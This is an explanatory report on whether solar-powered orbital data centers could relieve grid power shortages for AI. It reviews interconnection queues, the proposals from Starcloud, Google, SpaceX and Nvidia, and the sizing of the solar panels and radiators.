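# Orbital Data Centers Powered by Space Solar: Could They Relieve the Power Limits on AI?

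## The power shortage and the idea of computing in orbit

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of satellites, that carries AI chips and runs them on electricity from its own solar panels. The satellites would fly where the Sun almost never sets, do their computing on board and send only the results to the ground. SpaceX, Google and several startups plan to build them. A solar panel in the right orbit collects several times as much energy as the same panel on Earth, and a satellite doesn't need a grid connection, which now takes years to get in parts of the United States.

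The industry measures the size of AI data centers by the electrical power they draw, now usually in gigawatts (billions of watts). A gigawatt of compute means AI hardware that draws one gigawatt when running. That is enough power for about 750,000 American homes, according to an insurance executive whom Osmonbekov interviewed for *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026).

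In its April 2026 analysis, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centers' worldwide electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. A constant draw of one gigawatt uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year, so the average draw would rise from about 55 gigawatts to about 108. That increase of roughly 53 gigawatts in five years is a fair yardstick for any orbital plan. The projection already accounts for bottlenecks. Despite booming investment, the IEA left its central forecast close to the previous year's because builders cannot get enough equipment and grid connections to go faster. For the United States, Quartz (2026) reported that the research institute EPRI projects data centers will use 9% to 17% of the country's electricity by 2030, up from about 4% in 2023.

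### Why electricity holds up data centers

Before a customer of this size can connect, the utility studies whether its lines, transformers and power plants could carry the new load at the worst hour of the year. The two sides then sign an agreement, and any missing capacity is built. The waiting list for this process is called the interconnection queue. Data center companies typically ask for power within two years, but utilities take longer, partly because US electricity demand barely grew for about 25 years and the industry "got out of practice on building new infrastructure", as the grid consultant Rob Gramlich told Osmonbekov.

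*Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says*, an article in Energy Connects, covers a Princeton study that puts the wait for a grid connection at up to seven years. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor gives seven years as the average for a 100-megawatt connection in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. The two figures don't quite agree, since an average of seven years means that some customers wait longer. The safe reading is that connections take several years, and longest where data centers are already concentrated.

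The often-quoted figure of five years refers to a different queue, the one for power plants. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's latest annual count found 2,061 gigawatts of proposed generation and storage waiting in that queue, and plants took more than five years to go from request to operation, the American Public Power Association reported. This wait affects data centers indirectly, because a utility short of generation cannot promise a new gigawatt until a new plant connects to the grid.

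Requests to connect to the grid are a poor guide to real demand. On September 30, 2026, Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, held requests for 293 gigawatts of data centers, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). That is about nine times the 33.3 gigawatts its system has carried at most. Developers won't build all of that, since a request costs little and they can file for the same project in several places. Oncor submitted only 45 gigawatts to a new Texas process that screens large customers, and 10 of those were already running. The forecast from PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, is a better guide because it discounts requests for delay and for the chance that the project is canceled. Even with those discounts, PJM's 2026 forecast adds 39 gigawatts of demand from large customers by 2030, about a quarter of the system's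 current peak of 154 gigawatts, according to Kahrl and Frick's *Speed to Power* (2026), a Berkeley Lab study of slow grid connections.

Equipment is also in short supply. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, and most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver large power transformers. Local opposition, along with shortages of skilled labor and equipment, now threatens even projects backed by big technology companies, as Martucci reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026).

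AI data centers face shortages besides power, which complicates the case for moving them to orbit. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory chips and advanced packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit) as bottlenecks alongside turbines and grid connections, and the agency expects the memory shortage to last at least through the end of 2027. A satellite needs the same chips as a data center on the ground, so moving chips to orbit adds no computing in years when chips are the scarce input.

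The queues may also be starting to move. Power plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). In November 2026 PJM proposed to study large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review, as Howland reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026); FERC is the federal energy regulator. The proposal may not get data centers connected sooner, since similar reforms have disappointed before. But an orbital plan that matures in the 2030s has to compete with the grid as it will be then.

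### How builders avoid the queue on Earth

Many data center developers who need power quickly are installing their own power plants rather than waiting for a grid connection or for orbital data centers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation at its Memphis site, and OpenAI and Oracle have ordered turbines for campuses in Texas, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study by Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI.

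A data center that runs on on-site gas needs more generating capacity than its chips draw, because generators break down and need servicing, and because AI hardware can swing by more than half its rated load within a second. The IEA estimates that each gigawatt of demand requires 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generators. With turbines in short supply, the agency doubts that on-site gas is always the faster way to get power. About a fifth of the US projects it tracks by satellite had begun clearing land or building. The agency still expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030.

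Solar panels with batteries avoid the turbine backlog and need no fuel, but supplying power through every night and cloudy week takes a lot of batteries or a gas plant in reserve. Forethought thinks that some mix of gas, solar and batteries could let power grow as fast as computing, at a higher price than grid power.

The cheapest option may be to stay on the grid and agree to use less of its power when asked. A utility that cannot supply another gigawatt on the hottest afternoon of August can often supply it for most of the year. Several utilities now offer earlier connections to customers who agree to cut their use on instruction, and Kahrl and Frick describe temporary and permanent versions of this arrangement. A data center with its own turbines or batteries can make these cuts without switching off its chips. According to the Princeton study that Energy Connects covered, this can shorten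 the wait for a connection by as much as five years in some cases.

These workarounds are the main alternative to computing in orbit. Comparing a satellite with a seven-year wait in Virginia makes the satellite look better than it should, because a company that can afford to launch a gigawatt of compute can also afford turbines, panels and batteries on cheap land in Texas.

### Orbits with almost no night

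Low Earth orbit covers altitudes up to about 2,000 kilometers. Nearly all the proposed satellites would fly there, most of them around 500 to 650 kilometers up, because it is the cheapest orbit to reach and the closest to the ground, which keeps signal travel times short. A satellite at that height circles Earth in about an hour and a half. If its path crosses the middle of the day side and then the middle of the night side, it spends about 38% of each orbit in Earth's shadow, based on simple geometry, and needs batteries for power during that time.

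The dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of that. A satellite in this orbit follows the line on the globe where day meets night, passing close to both poles, with the Sun always off to one side. To stay on that line, the plane of the orbit has to turn by about one degree a day as Earth travels around the Sun. Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the pull of the bulge turns the orbital plane without an engine. At the right tilt, the plane makes exactly one turn a year. Orbits with this property are called sun-synchronous, and the dawn-dusk orbit is one of them.

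Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, with no clouds and almost no night. The advantage over a solar panel on the ground depends on where that panel is. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's orbital project, reports that a panel in orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy per year as one at mid-latitude. Forethought puts the advantage at three to five times over a good solar site. The lower range is the fairer comparison because a builder on the ground would choose a desert.

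### From beaming power to moving the computers

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues trace the idea of using this sunlight to Isaac Asimov's 1941 short story "Reason". In 1968 the engineer Peter Glaser proposed large satellites that would collect sunlight and beam the energy down as microwaves, which a field of antennas would convert into electricity. NASA and the US Department of Energy studied the scheme in the 1970s. High launch costs have since been an obstacle to building anything like it.

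The other obstacle was getting the power to the ground. Any beam spreads as it travels, and it spreads more if the wavelength is longer or the transmitter is narrower. A satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometers up, stays above one spot on the ground. If it sent 12-centimeter microwaves from an antenna one kilometer wide, the beam would be about 10 kilometers across when it reached the ground, and the receiving field would have to be about that wide. A satellite in low orbit can make a smaller spot, but it crosses the sky in around ten minutes, and then the next receiver must take over. Each conversion between electricity and microwaves also loses energy.

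Google's proposal, like others of its kind, would put the computers in orbit, use the energy there, and send data back to Earth. Data is far easier to send than power because the receiver only has to tell the signal from the noise, whereas a power beam is useful only if most of its energy arrives. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that a typical long-range laser link between satellites needs about a microwatt, a millionth of a watt, of received light. A satellite could use kilowatts of power to work out an answer and send it to Earth as a few thousand bytes of text.

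In Glaser's scheme, the satellite was a power plant, and the expensive, fragile equipment that used its power stayed on the ground, where technicians could reach it. An orbital data center has the disadvantage of putting that equipment in space too, along with all its waste heat.

### What the computers would do

The two forms of AI computing, training and inference, place very different demands on a satellite. Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. A large training run spreads one calculation over many thousands of chips, which must exchange results constantly. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Each request needs relatively few chips, and different machines can handle separate requests without communicating. Inference is therefore easier to move to orbit, and Forethought expects early orbital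 data centers to do little else.

A third term, takeoff, concerns timing. It means a period in which AI speeds up AI research, and perhaps industry as well, so that capabilities rise much faster than before. Some forecasters expect one to begin within the next few years. If they are right, a gigawatt of compute in 2028 could matter a great deal more than the same gigawatt in 2035. (Forethought also writes of a "slow" and a "fast" takeoff of orbital data centers, but means only how quickly companies launch them.)

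### Cheaper and faster are separate claims

Advocates of orbital computing often conflate two claims, that it will be cheaper than computing on the ground and that it will be faster to deploy. Musk, quoted by Forethought, makes the first claim, saying that "the lowest-cost place to put AI will be space" within two or three years. The argument for speed is that a satellite doesn't need a grid connection, a turbine or consent from local residents.

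The first claim, about dollars per gigawatt over the life of the hardware, depends mostly on the price of launch. The second, about dates, depends on how many satellites factories can build, how many rockets can fly and how soon regulators grant licences. Either claim could be true without the other. Orbital computing could cost more than computing on the ground and still find buyers if orbit were the only place to get power this year. Builders already pay extra for on-site gas for the same reason. Orbit could also become the cheapest option on paper while rockets carry up too little hardware each year to add much to total computing capacity. Forethought estimates that orbital data centers will match the cost of present-day ground ones within three to five years if SpaceX's Starship stays on track, but will supply no meaningful share of computing before 2030 unless AI transforms the economy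 first.

A company might well get one satellite into orbit sooner than a utility in Virginia can connect one building. But projects that joined the seven-year queue years ago are connecting now, and utilities still add gigawatts on the ground every year. Whether orbital data centers can relieve the shortage depends on how many gigawatts they can add each year, and from which year.

A reader judging a particular plan can take the checks in this order, because the later ones use the results of the earlier ones:

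1. How large are the solar panels, and the radiators that get rid of the heat? Their weight goes a long way toward setting the mass per kilowatt, the kilograms of satellite launched for each kilowatt of power it supplies.
2. How long do the chips last under radiation, when nobody can replace a dead one?
3. Can the links between satellites carry enough data for training, or only for inference?
4. What does it cost to launch a kilogram? Multiplied by the mass per kilowatt, this gives the launch bill.
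5. What does a gigawatt cost in total, against the grid and against a ground site with its own power?
6. How many gigawatts a year could factories and rockets deliver, and starting when?
7. Would licensing, collision risk, pollution or security stop the plan even if everything else worked?

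## Who proposes what, and what has flown

News coverage often gives as much space to a company that has published a drawing as to one with AI chips in orbit. A ladder with five rungs helps to tell them apart:

1. Paper study: a company publishes a design, perhaps with calculations, and has built nothing.
2. Licence filing: it asks a regulator for permission to fly the satellites. In the United States that is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).
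3. Licence granted: the regulator agrees, usually with conditions.
4. Test in orbit: at least one satellite runs AI chips in space.
5. Service at scale: customers pay for the computing, and there are megawatts of it or more.

The number of satellites in a filing is a ceiling, and asking for a high one costs little, so the number is weak evidence of how many the applicant will launch. Requests for grid connections around Dallas are inflated for the same reason.

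A company can also have a test satellite in orbit while its main plan is still a filing, because a single small satellite needs only its own, much simpler permission. The full plan and the test hardware therefore need separate columns. In early December 2026 the best-known plans stood like this:

| Plan | Full-scale version | Rung the full plan has reached | AI hardware launched so far |
|---|---|---|---|
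| Starcloud's 2024 station | One structure of about 5 gigawatts | Paper study | None |
| Starcloud's constellation | Up to 88,000 satellites, 20 gigawatts | Licence filing | One satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip |
| Google's Project Suncatcher | Tight clusters of small satellites, no total announced | Paper study | One satellite with four Google chips |
| SpaceX's Starmind | Up to 1 million satellites of about 120 kilowatts | Licence granted | None |

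Nobody has reached the fifth rung.

### Starcloud

Starcloud, a startup near Seattle, began with the largest design. Its 2024 white paper, *Why we should train AI in space*, describes a single station of about five gigawatts, powered by a sheet of solar panels roughly four kilometers on each side. Rockets would deliver the computers for a full station in 125 sealed modules of about 40 megawatts each, which would dock to the structure and share its power, cooling and data connections. The paper also claims large savings over a data center on the ground.

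Starcloud has flown something much smaller. In November 2025 it launched a satellite the size of a small refrigerator with one Nvidia H100, a chip that data centers on Earth use by the thousand. The company used it to run a version of Gemma, Google's small open model, and to train a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare. A single chip on the ground can do that kind of training in minutes. The flight showed that a data center chip can survive a launch and compute in orbit, but it did not test cooling at a useful scale, because an H100 draws at most about 0.7 kilowatts and a modern AI rack draws well over 100.

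Starcloud's main plan has changed since the white paper. The company has asked the FCC for a constellation of 88,000 satellites with 20 gigawatts of compute in total, according to the newsletter writer Rising (2026), in *Data Centers in Space*. That is about 227 kilowatts per satellite, less than a hundredth of a docked module's power. The white paper argued for training, but *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's latest funding is meant to pay for inference in orbit. Both changes make the plan easier to carry out, since separate satellites need no assembly and inference needs far less communication between them.

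Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Starcloud raised $250 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $2.3 billion, more than double its valuation five months earlier, as Jewett reported in *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* (2026). The company is building a 100,000-square-foot factory in Woodinville, Washington, for a model called Starcloud-3, according to Rising. Nvidia joined the funding round and is now both Starcloud's supplier and its shareholder, so its enthusiasm for the plan is not independent evidence.

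Securing launches is a harder problem. Dina points out that Starcloud has not yet secured any for after 2028, when SpaceX retires the Falcon 9, its main rocket today. Starcloud-3 is built to fly on Starship, the much larger rocket SpaceX is developing. SpaceX plans to sell orbital computing itself, so Starcloud would depend on a competitor for every launch.

Starcloud also plans two smaller flights. In late 2025 the company was aiming to launch its second satellite in October 2026, carrying several chips, including one from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. A separate prototype is due to go to lunar orbit in 2028 on a Firefly spacecraft, as Boyle reported in *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* (2026). The lunar flight may be useful to future Moon missions, but it has little bearing on electricity shortages in places such as Virginia.

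### Google's Suncatcher

Google calls Project Suncatcher a "moonshot", its word for long-range research that may never become a product. The design uses many small satellites flying close together in a dawn-dusk orbit. Each would carry Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and lasers would link the satellites into something like one data center.

Google originally planned to launch two prototypes, built with the satellite company Planet, by early 2027 to test the chips in space and the laser link between satellites (Beals, 2025, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*). It met part of that schedule early, launching one satellite with four TPUs on October 1, 2026, on a Falcon 9 shared with other customers (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Google confirmed contact with the satellite soon afterwards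 (Quintet, 2026, *Google Launches Project Suncatcher AI Satellite With SpaceX*).

Google has not yet tested the laser link, because a single satellite has nothing to connect to. It now plans to launch two more in 2027 for that test. The chip test came ahead of schedule, but the link test may or may not meet the early 2027 date. The link matters more to the design, and nobody has yet made separate satellites work as one AI computer, whereas Starcloud had already run a data center chip in orbit.

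The refrigerator-sized prototype has about a kilowatt of solar power and is expected to last one year. It will answer simple queries with a version of Gemma, but for only 15 minutes at a time, because the chips produce heat faster than the satellite can get rid of it. Rojas also reports that the radiators are among the satellite's heaviest parts. A commercial satellite would have to run its chips around the clock with over a hundred times the power.

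Beals, who leads the project, described the flight as "a very minimal test". Before launch, Google's engineers shook the satellite to simulate the vibration of the rocket and ran chips in a proton beam to simulate radiation. Google has not said whether or when it would build a working system. That caution makes its published numbers somewhat easier to trust than those of companies raising money for the idea.

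### SpaceX's Starmind

SpaceX has the largest plan, and it can launch the satellites on its own rockets. In January 2026 it asked the FCC for permission to fly up to one million data center satellites, and in February it bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which gave it a large user for the computing. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) refers to an authorization for the constellation, now named Starmind, and to a debris problem above 600 kilometers. That puts Starmind on the third rung, and none of its satellites has flown.

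The first model is AI1. SpaceX's *STARMIND* page lists an average of 120 kilowatts for the computers and a peak of 150, with an unfolded wingspan of 70 meters and height of 20 meters. The solar panels supply 150 kilowatts, or 250 watts per square meter, according to Quartz. A liquid loop with spare pumps carries heat from the chips to a radiator shielded against micrometeoroids. *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite*, a post on the vendor blog Basenor, gives the radiator's area as 110 square meters, citing the Starmind site.

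SpaceX's most useful figure for judging the plan is 70 kilowatts per ton. That is about 14 kilograms per kilowatt, which implies a satellite of roughly two tons. A gigawatt of compute would take about 8,300 such satellites at their average power. The full million would supply 120 gigawatts, more than twice the growth that the IEA projects for all the world's data centers between 2025 and 2030. All of SpaceX's numbers rest on a design target. The company published the specifications only days before it sold shares to the public, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, so it had a strong incentive to present the design favorably.

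### Nvidia's computer for the satellite

On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, the computer for AI1. Nvidia and SpaceX redesigned Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack for orbit to make it. The ground rack joins 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) and 36 ordinary processors into a single machine. Kyber Galaxy has the same number of each, and Nvidia is aiming for a third of the ground rack's mass and a third of its volume.

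Much of the reduction in size comes from removing cables. A circuit board in the middle of the box connects 18 compute blades to nine switch blades, which pass data between the GPUs. Nvidia also chose materials that give off little gas in a vacuum and added ways for the system to recover when radiation flips a bit.

The package weighs about half a metric ton, an Nvidia vice president said at a briefing, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72*. TechSpot found it unclear whether that includes the radiators and solar panels. It probably doesn't, since GeekRadar reports that the one-third target covers only the computer. If it doesn't, the computer would make up about a quarter of a two-ton AI1, leaving around a ton and a half for everything else. Lighter panels and radiators would therefore cut launch costs more than making the computer even lighter.

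Nvidia has not disclosed how much power Kyber Galaxy draws, and the satellite may not be able to run it at full speed. Musk compared AI1 to one rack of Nvidia's earlier GB300 generation, which draws about 140 kilowatts. That is less than the satellite's peak power but more than its average, so even the older rack could not run at full power continuously. If Kyber Galaxy needs as much, it will have to slow down for part of each day. The advertised speed of up to 3.6 exaflops per satellite (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second) is a peak in a low-precision number format. Nobody has measured the sustained speed, which will depend on power and cooling.

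### How firm the 2027 date is

In an August 2026 post reproduced by the technology site KOCPC, Musk wrote that the system would launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, "with significant scale in 2028". *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) reports that SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, also told investors in September to expect the first satellites in 2027. Nvidia is targeting 2027 too, but TechSpot notes that its announcement gives no firm delivery date and offers features only on a "when-and-if-available" basis.

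A first launch around the end of 2027 is believable. SpaceX put its 10,000th Starlink internet satellite into orbit in March 2026, so it can build satellites in quantity, and launching a handful of AI1s would not require a cheap rocket. "Significant scale" a few months later is much harder to believe. In Nvidia's announcement, Musk tied large-scale deployment to full reuse of Starship, in which SpaceX recovers and reflies both stages. His dates for ambitious projects also tend to slip. In 2017 he aimed to land cargo ships on Mars in 2022, which did not happen.

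SpaceX is not relying on orbit for the computing it needs next year. Griessel reports that the company wants 5 to 10 gigawatts of data centers on Earth by 2027. Matching that in orbit would take between 42,000 and 83,000 AI1 satellites, at least four times the number of Starlinks the company had launched by March 2026.

### Blue Origin, China and the smaller companies

Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, applied to the FCC in March 2026 for permission to operate up to 51,600 data center satellites under the name Project Sunrise. The company has its own large rocket, New Glenn, so it would not have to buy launches from SpaceX. It has not yet flown an AI satellite.

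China has put more AI satellites into orbit than any US company, though for a different purpose. In May 2025, the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, which they plan to expand to 2,800. The satellites analyze data in orbit and share it over laser links. Together, the 12 have about as much computing power as a handful of H100s. In November 2025, a separate group in Beijing announced a plan, still only a paper study, to put a data center of more than a gigawatt in a dawn-dusk orbit by 2035.

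Several smaller companies are working with Nvidia on space computing, including Aetherflux, Axiom Space, Kepler Communications and Sophia Space, according to Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026). One attraction of space computing is that satellites can process data where they collect it. An Earth-observation satellite takes far more pictures than it can easily send down, and many of them show only clouds. The European Space Agency's Φsat-2 satellite already uses an onboard processor to find the cloudy ones.

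This is a sensible business, and TechSpot considers it a more concrete case for Kyber Galaxy than serving customers on the ground. But it does little for the power shortage, because sorting satellite pictures in orbit takes only a small load off data centers on Earth. To relieve the grid, satellites have to take over work that people on Earth now send to data centers, such as answering chatbot questions or writing code. Companies use the name "orbital data center" for both jobs, so whether a plan could relieve the grid depends on which one its satellites would do.

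### One station or many satellites

An assembled station like the one in Starcloud's white paper has an advantage for AI because its chips can exchange data through ordinary cables and optical fibers, as they do on the ground. The station could therefore, in principle, train large models. Its modules also share one power system and one cooling system.

Such a structure would be difficult to build. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object that people or robots would have to assemble it in space, that it would have more trouble avoiding collisions, and that the frame would add mass. The International Space Station took more than a decade and dozens of flights to assemble, and its original solar wings produce 84 to 120 kilowatts. A single 40-megawatt module would need more than 300 times as much power. Cooling also gets harder with size, because pumps have to push liquid from the chips to radiators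 that may be hundreds of meters away.

Free-flying satellites don't need to be assembled in orbit. A factory can build thousands of identical ones, a failure disables only one satellite, and the next batch can carry newer chips. But every satellite needs its own engines, steering and communications, and the satellites can exchange data only by laser or radio.

SpaceX and Google deal with that last problem in different ways. SpaceX puts a whole rack of 72 GPUs, wired together, in each satellite, so a satellite can run any model that fits on one rack without using other satellites' GPUs. The results go to the ground through the Starlink network. For inference, a satellite may need only its own rack and the Starlink connection.

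Google wants its satellites to work together, which means flying them much closer than anyone has before. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an example with 81 satellites inside a circle of one kilometer radius, where neighbors stay roughly 100 to 200 meters apart. Holding that formation takes relatively little fuel because two orbits of the same size take the same time to complete, even if one is slightly more stretched. Google would give each satellite its own slightly stretched orbit, so the satellites would circle one another during each trip around Earth and then return to the same relative positions.

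Earth's equatorial bulge would slowly distort the pattern. In the paper's simplified calculation, a small change to the cluster's shape reduces the correction needed to less than three meters per second a year for each kilometer between a satellite and the cluster's center. Air drag and other small forces would require more correction, but the paper predicts modest fuel use overall.

At a fixed spacing, the number of satellites in a flat cluster grows with the square of its radius. If each of the 81 satellites had the power of an AI1, the cluster would supply just under 10 megawatts. Supplying a gigawatt at the same spacing would take a cluster about 20 kilometers across, with more than 8,000 satellites constantly changing places. An AI1 is 70 meters wide, which leaves little room for error when the next satellite is 100 meters away. Google would need smaller satellites or wider gaps, and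 wider gaps would make the fastest laser links harder to achieve. Neighboring satellites could also block one another's radiators.

Muon Space, a satellite manufacturer, has announced a design between the two. Its Condor-Ultra satellite packs flat and fills the whole cargo space of a Starship, according to Aviation Week's *Muon Space Plans ‘Starship-Class’ Orbital Data Center*. It would be as large as one launch allows and would still need no assembly in orbit.

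For the next several years, the companies have more or less settled on separate satellites. Starcloud has moved to them from its earlier station design, and SpaceX and Google have proposed only separate satellites. A plan that depends on robots assembling kilometers of structure should count as a paper study, even if its drawings are detailed.

### How much AI compute is in orbit today

All the AI compute in orbit probably draws less than ten kilowatts, though there is no official count. Starcloud's H100 draws at most 0.7 kilowatts, if the satellite is still working a year after launch. Google's prototype has about one kilowatt for the whole spacecraft and can use its chips only in bursts. The 12 Chinese satellites probably add a few kilowatts, as would Starcloud's second satellite if it launched on schedule.

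Data centers on the ground drew an average of about 55 gigawatts in 2025, more than five million times the orbital total. One working AI1 would multiply that orbital total by at least 12.

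## Sizing the solar panels and the radiators

Solar panels and the radiators that get rid of heat account for most of an orbital data center's area and much of its weight. SpaceX has released enough numbers about the AI1 satellite to check the size of both. The satellite's computers draw 120 kilowatts on average, so the calculations below start from that load and then scale up to a gigawatt.

### How much panel a satellite needs

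Of the 1,361 watts of sunlight that reach each square meter in orbit, a good silicon cell turns about 22% into electricity. Cells cover about 90% of a panel, with gaps, frame and wiring taking up the rest. The yield is therefore

1,361 × 0.22 × 0.90 ≈ 270 watts per square meter.

At that yield, 120 kilowatts takes about 450 square meters of panel, slightly more than a basketball court, and a gigawatt takes about 3.7 square kilometers. Starcloud's proposed five-gigawatt sheet, four kilometers on each side, has 3.2 square kilometers per gigawatt, which is a little optimistic but not absurd.

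AI1 has more panel area than this. SpaceX expects 250 watts per square meter and 150 kilowatts in total, which means about 600 square meters. Part of the extra area makes up for power lost before it reaches the chips. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, puts the loss in power conditioning and distribution at 5% to 12%. Pumps, lasers and steering also need power.

Radiation also damages the cells, so panels produce less power as they age. Traditional spacecraft use triple-junction cells, which stack three materials that each absorb a different part of the spectrum. They lose only about 0.2% of their output a year, according to Forethought, but they cost $50 to $100 per watt. Starlink satellites use ordinary silicon cells at 20 to 50 cents per watt. Forethought assumes that these lose 8% a year, which leaves 66% of the original power after five years. Guaranteeing 120 kilowatts at the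 end of that period would require launching 1.5 times as much panel. Including conversion losses, the required area rises from 450 square meters to about 730. Turyshev's base case, scaled down from one megawatt, gives about 680.

AI1's 600 square meters fall short of both figures. If 150 kilowatts is the output of new panels, and they age as fast as Forethought assumes, the array will drop below 120 kilowatts in less than three years. This may matter less than it seems, because Forethought also assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year and are not replaced. Only 62% of them would still work after five years, and the panels, at 66% of their original output, could power all of those. Forethought mentions this possible saving but doesn't calculate it. Under its assumptions, a builder could leave out nearly all of the extra panel area.

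### Time in Earth's shadow

At the altitudes SpaceX and Google have chosen, even a dawn-dusk orbit has eclipses. Because Earth's axis is tilted, the orbit leans away from the line between day and night for part of the year, and around one solstice the satellite passes through Earth's shadow on every orbit. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the time in shadow at up to 35 minutes a day.

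That looks too low. The standard shadow formula, which Turyshev gives, yields about 20 minutes of shadow per orbit at 600 kilometers in the worst weeks, or about five hours a day over 15 orbits. But the eclipse season lasts only about three months, and the satellite is in shadow for about 4% of the year. Forethought's assumption of 95% sunlight is close to that.

Running the chips through a 20-minute eclipse takes about 40 kilowatt-hours. With mid-range values from Turyshev for battery weight, wear and safe depth of discharge, the battery would weigh around 430 kilograms, about a fifth of AI1's weight. The operator could instead idle the chips during eclipses and lose 4% of the year's computing. That looks better unless customers need the satellite to run continuously.

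### Why one estimate is eight times and another three to five

Google estimates that a solar panel in orbit produces up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground, while Forethought estimates three to five times as much. Both figures are sound because Google and Forethought used different ground sites for comparison.

The difference comes from the capacity factor, a panel's average output as a share of its rated output. Forethought uses 95% in orbit and 28% to 32% on the ground, the range for desert panels that turn to follow the Sun. Dividing 95 by 32 gives a ratio of about 3. The true ratio is higher, because manufacturers rate ground panels for sunlight of 1,000 watts per square meter, and the same panel receives 1,361 in orbit. Including the stronger sunlight and using the 28% ground figure raises the ratio to 4.6.

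The ratio would reach eight only if the ground panel's capacity factor were as low as about 16%, which is what a fixed panel gets under a fairly cloudy sky at middle latitudes.

Solar cells degrade much faster in orbit than on the ground, which offsets some of orbit's advantage. Forethought estimates that one kilowatt of continuous power needs 1.6 kilowatts of new panels in orbit, compared with 3.5 to 4.6 on the ground. A ground site also needs batteries or gas for the night, so panel capacity alone doesn't show which is cheaper.

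### Why a vacuum doesn't cool anything

Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat. On Earth, moving air or water carries the heat away. Space is cold, but like the vacuum in a thermos flask, it contains almost nothing that could carry heat. A satellite can therefore lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light.

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the rate:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here P is the heat radiated in watts, A is the area of the radiating surface in square meters, and T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity ε is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits, about 0.9 for good radiator coatings. At 20°C, a surface with such a coating radiates about 377 watts per square meter. A flat panel with both faces open to space radiates twice that.

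The radiator panel also absorbs direct sunlight, sunlight reflected off Earth, and Earth's own infrared glow, so designers have to subtract this heat from what the panel emits. Turyshev calculates that a radiator has to be 25% larger if it absorbs 20% as much heat as it emits, and 67% larger if it absorbs 40%. Designers therefore use white coatings that reflect sunlight but emit infrared well, and they turn the panel edge-on to the Sun. On the International Space Station, for example, the white radiators are separate from the solar arrays and perpendicular to them (World Economic Forum, 2026).

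Forethought's worked example is a two-sided white panel at 20°C. It emits 770 watts per square meter and absorbs 137, for a net of 633. The calculation makes two poor assumptions whose effects nearly cancel. The first is that one face points at the Sun, which a designer would avoid. The second concerns Earth's infrared. A surface absorbs infrared about as readily as it emits it, but Forethought assumes that white paint reflects infrared as well as it reflects sunlight. A panel edge-on to the Sun that takes in Earth's infrared on both faces would absorb about 125 watts per square meter, so the net barely changes.

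Temperature matters far more than these corrections. Because T enters the law to the fourth power, a 10% rise in absolute temperature cuts the area needed by almost a third. Forethought's net figures give these sizes:

| Radiator temperature | Heat removed per square meter | Area for 120 kilowatts | Area for a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 633 watts | 190 m² | 1.6 km² |
| 40°C | 866 watts | 139 m² | 1.2 km² |
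| 80°C | 1,485 watts | 81 m² | 0.7 km² |
| 150°C | 3,208 watts | 37 m² | 0.3 km² |

Even the coolest radiator in the table is less than half the size of the solar panels. A panel produces about 250 watts of electricity per square meter, while a radiator at room temperature can shed more than 600 watts of heat from the same area. The sunlight that the cells don't convert also turns into heat, but the panels radiate that heat themselves.

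### Testing AI1's radiator

AI1 has 110 square meters of radiator. At the average load of 120 kilowatts, each square meter must radiate 1,091 watts. Solving the Stefan-Boltzmann law for temperature, with an emissivity of 0.9 and ignoring absorbed heat for now, gives a panel temperature of 48°C if both faces radiate and 109°C if only one does. A one-sided radiator would be hotter than the chips it is meant to cool, so the design works only if both faces radiate.

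Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) reports from Musk's launch video that SpaceX's radiator flies "knife-edge to the sun" and radiates from both faces, with a design figure of about 1,400 watts per square meter. Over the radiator's 110 square meters, that comes to 154 kilowatts, almost exactly the satellite's peak load, so the 1,400 watts must count both faces together. If each face radiated that much, the panel would be at 134°C.

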